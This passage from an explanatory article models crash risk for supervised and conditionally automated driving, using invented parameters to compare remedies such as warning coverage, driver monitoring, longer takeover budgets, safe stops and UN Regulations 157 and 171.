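The driver in this example misses one failure in ten on all roads. The automated car is still 60% safer than manual driving on the freeway, but its crash rate is five times as high on other roads. If 93% of the automated miles and 30% of the manual miles are on freeways, as in Goodall's data, the overall crash rates are 1.07 for the automation and 1.7 for manual driving, so the automation seems 37% safer. Manual driving on the automation's mix of roads would also have a rate of 1.07, so the apparent benefit comes entirely from the choice of road.

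If people start to use the system off the freeway, and those roads come to make up 42% of automated miles, the crash rate rises to 4.4, compared with 1.4 for manual driving on the same roads. This happens even though neither the software nor the driver has become any worse. Tesla's FSD now has the same share of non-highway miles, but its published crash rate is low, so probably either its λ off the highway is far below the one in this example or its drivers are much more watchful there.

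### Which result would refute the example

With accurate mileage, crash records can establish the total λq + s for a particular kind of crash, and the manual rate m. Investigators can also estimate how much of the total is s. Crash records alone cannot separate λ from q, because they omit every failure that the driver caught. They also can't give c, the attentive share A or the distribution of takeover times, which all require data on successful takeovers.

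Tesla's figure of one major collision per 6.0 million miles is consistent with very different values of λ and q. If 18% of police-reported crashes with FSD set off an airbag, as in the national data, there are about 0.93 police-reported crashes per million miles. With s = 0, that rate fits λ = 100 and a vigilant driver who misses 0.9% of failures, λ = 11 and the running example's q of 8.7%, or λ = 1 and a driver who misses 93%. If s is positive, λq must be smaller.

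The running example predicts 8.7 police-reported crashes per million miles, which corresponds to about one airbag crash every 640,000 miles. This airbag-crash rate is more than nine times the rate Tesla reports. Tesla's data are unlikely to be missing almost nine out of ten airbag crashes, so the invented values of λ and q cannot both be right for Teslas using FSD today. This comparison does not show whether FSD is safer than manual driving on the same roads.

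Five million automated miles would be enough for a fair test of the example. It predicts about 44 police-reported crashes over that distance, compared with 10 if the automation is exactly as safe as manual driving, and a gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. A result near 10 would refute the predicted fourfold increase. Refuting the broader claim that supervised driving is worse than manual driving would require the whole margin of error for the ratio of supervised to manual crash rates to lie below 1. If the true difference were only 10%, as in Goodall's adjusted figures, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 750 million miles in each mode.

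Tesla's fleet has driven much further than that, so the obstacle is the lack of matched crash and mileage data. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, including manual driving, and for the type of road in each crash under investigation. It did not ask for the mileage to be broken down by type of road. Without that breakdown, analysts would still have to estimate where people use the automation, as Goodall did using data from 25 cars.

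## Finding which changes lower the predicted risk

The car in the running example is invented, but the example can show which remedies would help most if a real car failed as often and its drivers responded as slowly. The method is to change one value, keep the others fixed and recalculate the crash rate.

### Changing one value at a time

| Change from the running example | Crashes from announced failures | Crashes from silent failures | Total |
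|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Fully attentive drivers (A = 1) | 1.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Time budget of 10 seconds for announced failures | 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Automatic safe stop that works in 80% of missed requests | 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Warning coverage of 90% | 3.8 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 90% coverage and the safe stop | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 90% coverage, the safe stop and fully attentive drivers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

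*Crashes per million miles, with invented numbers. Manual driving has 2.*

With 90% coverage, for example, the car announces 90 of its 100 critical failures. Drivers miss 4.2% of those and 13.2% of the 10 silent ones, so the crash rate is 90 × 0.042 + 10 × 0.132 = 5.1.

No single change brings the rate close to that of manual driving. A longer budget and a safe stop affect only announced failures, so even perfect versions would leave the 6.6 crashes that silent failures cause. Better coverage turns silent failures into announced ones, which lets the safe stop prevent more crashes, from 1.7 per million miles at 50% coverage to 3.0 at 90%.

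Together, 90% coverage and the safe stop lower the predicted crash risk almost to that of manual driving. The 10 failures in 100 that remain silent cause nearly two-thirds of the remaining crashes. A silent failure is about 16 times as likely to end in a crash as an announced one, because the car cannot request a takeover or make a safe stop in response to a problem it has not detected.

The best remedy depends on the car. If a car already announced 95% of its failures, a 10-second budget would cut its crash rate from 4.7 to 1.5, while full attention would cut it only to 2.3.

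### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, and *UN Regulation No. 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. The United Nations treaty list shows 57 parties to Regulation 157, which first came into force in January 2021.

| | Level 2 (Regulation 171) | Level 3 (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Motorways and other roads | Only roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic |
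| Top speed | The country's speed limit | 130 km/h, or 60 km/h if the car cannot change lanes during a safe stop |
| Limits of the automation | The car must aim to detect them, and the maker must justify any it cannot detect | The car must recognise every situation that requires a takeover |
| Driver | Hands and eyes monitored | In the seat, belted and available to take over |
| If the driver does not respond | Safe stop begins at most 10 seconds after the first escalated warning | Safe stop begins at least 10 seconds after the takeover request, or sooner after a severe failure |

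*Regulation 157 as amended in January 2023, and the original text of Regulation 171, in force since September 2024.*

In the model's terms, Regulation 157 requires a warning coverage of c = 1, while Regulation 171 sets no minimum. With c = 1 and nothing else changed, the running example would have 4.2 crashes per million miles, or 0.8 with the safe stop.

Regulation 157 also requires the car to manage all situations while the system is on, including failures, and to brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. A car that met these requirements perfectly would keep driving safely until someone took over, and a takeover request would seldom involve a critical failure. Real cars may not fully meet them. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite a hazard analysis that found 87 potentially unsafe control actions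 in such systems. The causes included software faults, limited sensors and overreliant drivers.

Regulation 171 relies more on the driver. The manufacturer must fit automatic emergency braking and design the car so that the driver has time to react to a failure and control its effects.

### Announcing more failures

The car can announce a failure only if it detects that its performance has fallen below what the road demands. Regulation 157 requires continuous self-checks, such as confirming after the car starts that its sensors have detected an object at or beyond the range the manufacturer declares. This check can reveal a dirty or misaligned sensor, but not that the software has misclassified a stray line as a lane marking with high confidence, so the last few silent failures are probably the hardest to eliminate.

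Better coverage may also make drivers worse at noticing silent failures. Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, described this effect in aviation to Consumer Reports around 2019. In 1987, the distracted pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight from Detroit forgot to configure their aircraft for takeoff, an electrical fault silenced the alarm that should have warned them, and the crash killed 156 people. Casner said that pilots had begun to listen for warnings instead of looking for problems.

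If drivers did the same, the benefit of better coverage could disappear. For example, if coverage rose to 90% but drivers then missed half of the silent failures instead of 13.2%, the crash rate would be 8.8, slightly higher than before.

### Driver monitoring and attention reminders

A driver-monitoring system tracks the driver's eyes, head or hands and reminds the driver when they disengage from driving. Under Regulation 171, at speeds above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away must get a warning within 5 seconds, a stronger one within another 3, and an instruction to take control within another 5. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop within 18 seconds of the driver looking away. A separate timer triggers a warning when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

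Reminders work mainly by cutting long inattentive spells short. In the two-state model of attention, inattentive spells last 10 seconds on average. If a reminder ended every spell that reached 5 seconds, the average would fall to 10(1 − e^(−0.5)), or 3.9 seconds. The attentive share A would rise from 0.80 to 0.91, and the crash rate would fall from 8.7 to 6.7. But a driver who looks away just as a silent failure begins would get the first reminder 5 seconds later, when the 5-second budget had run out.

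A camera also can't directly detect whether the driver is thinking about the road, as the introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges. If drivers spent half of their inattentive time looking at the road, keeping their eyes on the road all the time would raise A only to 0.9 and leave 6.9 crashes per million miles. This limit showed up on Victor and colleagues' test track, where 28% of the drivers who had to act crashed despite reminders.

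Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that drivers can stop paying attention to one part of the task while still attending to others. He doubts that anyone whose car has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth, though that driver may still be watching for the lane-keeping errors that the car makes every week. Koopman wants driver monitoring to become attention management, in which the car helps the driver stay alert, drives more cautiously when that fails, and refuses to operate for someone who won't pay attention. Some drivers have cheated monitoring systems by wearing sunglasses to block gaze tracking, or by holding a phone above the steering wheel so that they seemed to be looking at the road.

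*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) presents a formal model for choosing when to give reminders. The model extends the two-state model to three levels: attentive, semi-attentive and inattentive. In the design, sensors record the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating, and a neural network predicts whether the driver would respond to a takeover request, how quickly and how well. A controller then chooses which of two alerts to use and whether to slow the car.

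Calinescu and colleagues modelled the drive as a continuous-time Markov chain, which jumps between states at set average rates. Each state combines a level of attention, the alerts in use and the speed. For each of the 16 combinations in which the driver is not fully attentive, the controller can choose among eight settings, which allows 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly varying and recombining the best candidates, and calculated each candidate's expected risk, nuisance and progress over a four-hour drive. They kept the controllers that no other candidate beat on one measure without doing worse on another. A carmaker would still have to decide how much nuisance to accept for a given reduction in risk.

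In the running example, slowing from 70 to 50 mph gives a driver approaching a fixed hazard 7 seconds instead of 5, or 9.8 instead of 7. If the car slowed this much whenever the driver was inattentive, the crash rate would fall to 5.8, almost as low as with full attention. But it would spend a fifth of the journey at 50 mph, and faster traffic might run into it.

The evidence for this approach is still theoretical. Calinescu and colleagues described it as work in progress and had not tested the complete system on drivers. The results depend on how quickly people lose attention, on which the researchers found little data, and on how well each alert restores their attention.

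### Longer and adaptive time budgets

In the running example, a 10-second budget cuts the chance of a late takeover from 2.0% to 0.3% for attentive drivers and from 13.2% to 3.3% for inattentive ones. To provide that budget, the car has to detect the problem at least 10 seconds ahead, and at 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in that time. If the car could detect only half of its announced failures that early, the crash rate would fall to 7.9 instead of 7.0.

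Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied giving more time to drivers who need it in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving*. In a simulator, 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h to steer around a crash on a motorway, always with a time budget of 7 seconds. Traffic density and the difficulty of the memory task they were doing when the request came both varied.

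Drivers were most satisfied, felt least at risk and braked more gently when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. The researchers therefore proposed setting the time budget by predicting each driver's takeover time and adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. In the same experiment, this rule matched the budgets drivers said they wanted with 13% less average error than a fixed 7-second budget.

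The experiment doesn't show that the extra time caused the better driving. Because everyone had 7 seconds, the drivers with at least 5 seconds left were those who had taken over within 2 seconds. They may have been more skilled or faced an easier scene. Nobody crashed or drove with an adaptive time budget. The rule also oddly gives 9.35 seconds to a driver expected to take 3.0 seconds, but only 8.4 to one expected to take 3.1.

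In the running example, the rule would give attentive drivers 8.85 seconds and inattentive drivers 9.3, based on their median takeover times. The crash rate would fall to 7.3. A fixed budget of 8.9 seconds for everyone would also give 7.3, so nearly all the benefit comes from having more time rather than from adapting it to the driver. Adaptation could matter more if drivers differed more.

Even 10 seconds may not be enough for a driver to regain a full picture of the traffic. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds before they watched the road as much as in normal manual driving. Giving drivers more time can therefore reduce late takeovers without preventing all the crashes that follow timely ones.

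### Automatic safe stops

A safe stop, which regulators call a minimum risk manoeuvre, replaces the missing human response with a simple automatic one. Under Regulation 157, the car must stop in the safest place it can reach, with its hazard lights on, and should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. If it can't change lanes, it stops in its current lane.

The timing of the stop limits which crashes it can prevent. A car at 130 km/h that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at that rate takes another 9 seconds to stop and travels about 520 metres in total. For a known event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must make its request early enough to stop before reaching it. But an announced failure in the running example leaves only 7 seconds, so a stop that begins after 10 would be too late. To prevent 80% of those crashes, the car would have to stop immediately,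 as Regulation 157 allows after a severe failure, or make an emergency manoeuvre. The 80% is invented, and neither regulation sets a success rate.

At Level 2, the safe stop protects mainly against a driver who is asleep or ill, because the car begins it when the driver is unresponsive, not when it detects a failure. A Level 3 car can take longer to react to a sleeping driver. It may wait 30 seconds after the last signs that the driver is available before it gives a warning, another 15 before it requests a takeover, and at least 10 more before it begins to stop. That is 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, during which the automation has to handle any problem without the driver.

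Stopping can also cause crashes. Calinescu and colleagues regard stopping in a motorway lane as a last resort. Suppose the car also makes one harmless takeover request every 100 miles, and 0.9% of drivers have not responded after 10 seconds, as in the running example. The car would then make about 90 needless stops per million miles. If another vehicle hit the car in 1% of these stops, s would rise by 0.9 crashes per million miles. The best two-part remedy would then give 3.0 crashes per million miles instead of 2.1.

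### Restricting the automation to easier roads

Restricting the automation to places where it fails less often lowers λ. For the running example's driver, λ would have to fall from 100 to 23 for the predicted risk to match a manual rate of 2. On freeways, where Goodall's data suggest a manual rate of about 1.2, λ would have to fall to about 14.

Weather restrictions can help just as much. In the earlier example, the car had 44 crashes per million miles in rain and glare, which made up a tenth of its mileage. Suppose its automation were disabled in those conditions, and people driving by hand had 5 crashes per million miles in them. The overall rate would fall from 4.85 crashes per million miles to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.95.

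Koopman argues that the car must enforce these limits itself. He points to numerous severe crashes in which the driver left a Level 2 system on in conditions it wasn't designed for. A driver also can't easily judge how worn a lane marking must be before the camera can't detect it, or when haze has become fog. Cadillac's Super Cruise combined such a restriction with eye tracking. Consumer Reports said its testers had praised both features, though their praise doesn't show that either one reduced crashes.

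### Why some makers paused Level 3

Level 3 combines most of these remedies, but Mercedes-Benz and BMW left it out of revised models in 2026, largely because of high cost, weak demand and narrow operating conditions. Bazilinskyy and colleagues say frequent takeover requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers suitably engaged also contributed to such setbacks. They report that carmakers' stated plans include moving directly to Level 4 and bringing Level 3 back.

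The restrictions that help with safety also make Level 3 less attractive to buyers. Bad weather, roadworks, tunnels, merges and darkness can each end a Level 3 drive, so buyers pay for equipment they often can't use. A high crash rate was not among the reported reasons for the pauses, so the pauses don't show that Level 3 is dangerous.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues also tested how people use such a system in real traffic jams. Eight professional driving assessors sat behind a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car while a hidden person drove. They knew they could look away, but most kept watching the traffic and preparing to intervene. That suggests A can stay high at Level 3 for a short time. However, these were experts on their first drive, and the researchers had asked them to think aloud, which probably helped keep them alert.

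### Removing the driver's fallback role

If nobody in the car has to take over, the driver's attention and takeover time no longer matter. The crash rate becomes λ + s₀, where s₀ is the rate of crashes that would happen even with an empty driver's seat. This rate is 100 crashes per million miles in the running example, so λ must fall at least fiftyfold before removing the need for a human takeover lowers the crash rate.

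Remote staff can provide some of the missing backup. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) estimated how many remote operators a fleet would need if they supervised only motorway merges. They reconstructed a day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties. They counted a merging car as needing an operator only if it and a vehicle already on the motorway could both reach the merge point within a short time.

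They then used a queueing formula to estimate how often every operator would be busy. If a merges need supervision at the same time on average, and there are k operators, the share that gets no operator is

(aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

In a hypothetical case with a = 10, ten operators would leave 21% of merges unsupervised, and twenty would leave 0.2%. Sharing operators across a larger region makes better use of them, because some places are quiet when others are busy.

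Hickert and colleagues found that the fleet would need over 99% fewer operators than if every car had its own supervisor. This staffing result assumes that the car can handle ordinary lane driving alone, and it doesn't show how often a remote operator would prevent a collision. Merges are also predictable, so the system can call an operator at the right time. An operator who joins only on request can't correct a failure elsewhere that the system doesn't detect.

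A car can need remote help often and still have a low λ. Hickert and colleagues cite a figure that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, or 200,000 to 400,000 times per million miles. If all of these had been critical failures, the operators would have had to miss no more than one in 100,000 to match the running example's manual rate, so nearly all of them must have been harmless.

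Continuous remote supervision has the same weakness as supervision from the driver's seat. Koopman warns that a company could put one person in charge of ten cars, call the system Level 2 and avoid the rules for autonomous vehicles. If that person divided their attention equally, A could be no more than 0.1 for each car. At A = 0.1, with the running example's other values, each car would have 21 crashes per million miles.

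### The dispute over skipping the middle levels

Missy Cummings, who was then studying automation at Duke University, told Consumer Reports, "We should either fully automate or we should leave people substantially in the loop." She thought even driver monitoring did not go far enough. Google reached a similar conclusion when it abandoned its supervised design. Kelly Funkhouser of Consumer Reports had found in earlier university research that partial automation lengthened drivers' reaction times by almost 50%, and that the effect grew the longer the automation was on.

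Casner disagreed. He said that automation had created new kinds of error in aviation, but that special training and better systems had eventually made flying much safer. He thought that drivers who used automation intelligently would save lives too. Norman pointed out, however, that drivers have far less training than pilots. David Friedman of Consumer Reports thought that carmakers could reduce the danger by warning inattentive drivers, limiting where the automation works and improving its emergency fallback. Koopman largely agrees with Friedman but sets stricter conditions.

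In the model, the two sides need different values of λ and β, where β measures how strongly drivers relax as failures become rarer. The model predicts that unsupervised automation is safer than manual driving if λ is below 2. Supervision is therefore worth having as an intermediate step only if supervised automation is also safer than manual driving for some range of λ above 2.

| How drivers respond to rarer failures | Range of λ in which supervision beats manual driving but an empty seat does not |
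|---|---|
| Miss probability stays at 8.7% (β = 0) | 2 to 23 |
| Miss probability rises moderately (β = 0.5) | 2 to 5.3 |
| Miss probability rises as fast as failures become rarer (β = 1) | None |

*Critical failures per million miles, starting from the running example, with m = 2 and s = 0.*

Cummings's position is strongest if β is near 1 or higher. Until the car was nearly good enough to drive alone, improving the automation would then bring no benefit and people would be safer driving by hand. If β is lower, her position holds only if real cars have failure rates above the range in the table.

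Casner's position holds only if β is well below 1 and the car is already within that range. If monitoring kept drivers fully attentive at every failure rate, the range would widen to between 2 and 39. A Level 3 car could also qualify at λ = 100, but only if it announced at least 91% of its failures and had the 80% effective safe stop.

If Casner is right, skipping the middle levels would lead to more crashes. With λ = 10 and the running example's driver, a supervised car would have 0.9 crashes per million miles, so keeping it off the road would mean about 1.1 more crashes over that distance. If λ is 100, selling the same car would instead cause 6.7 more crashes over the same distance. Nobody has published a value of β for ordinary owners, and outsiders don't know λ for the cars on sale, so neither side can yet show that its conditions hold.
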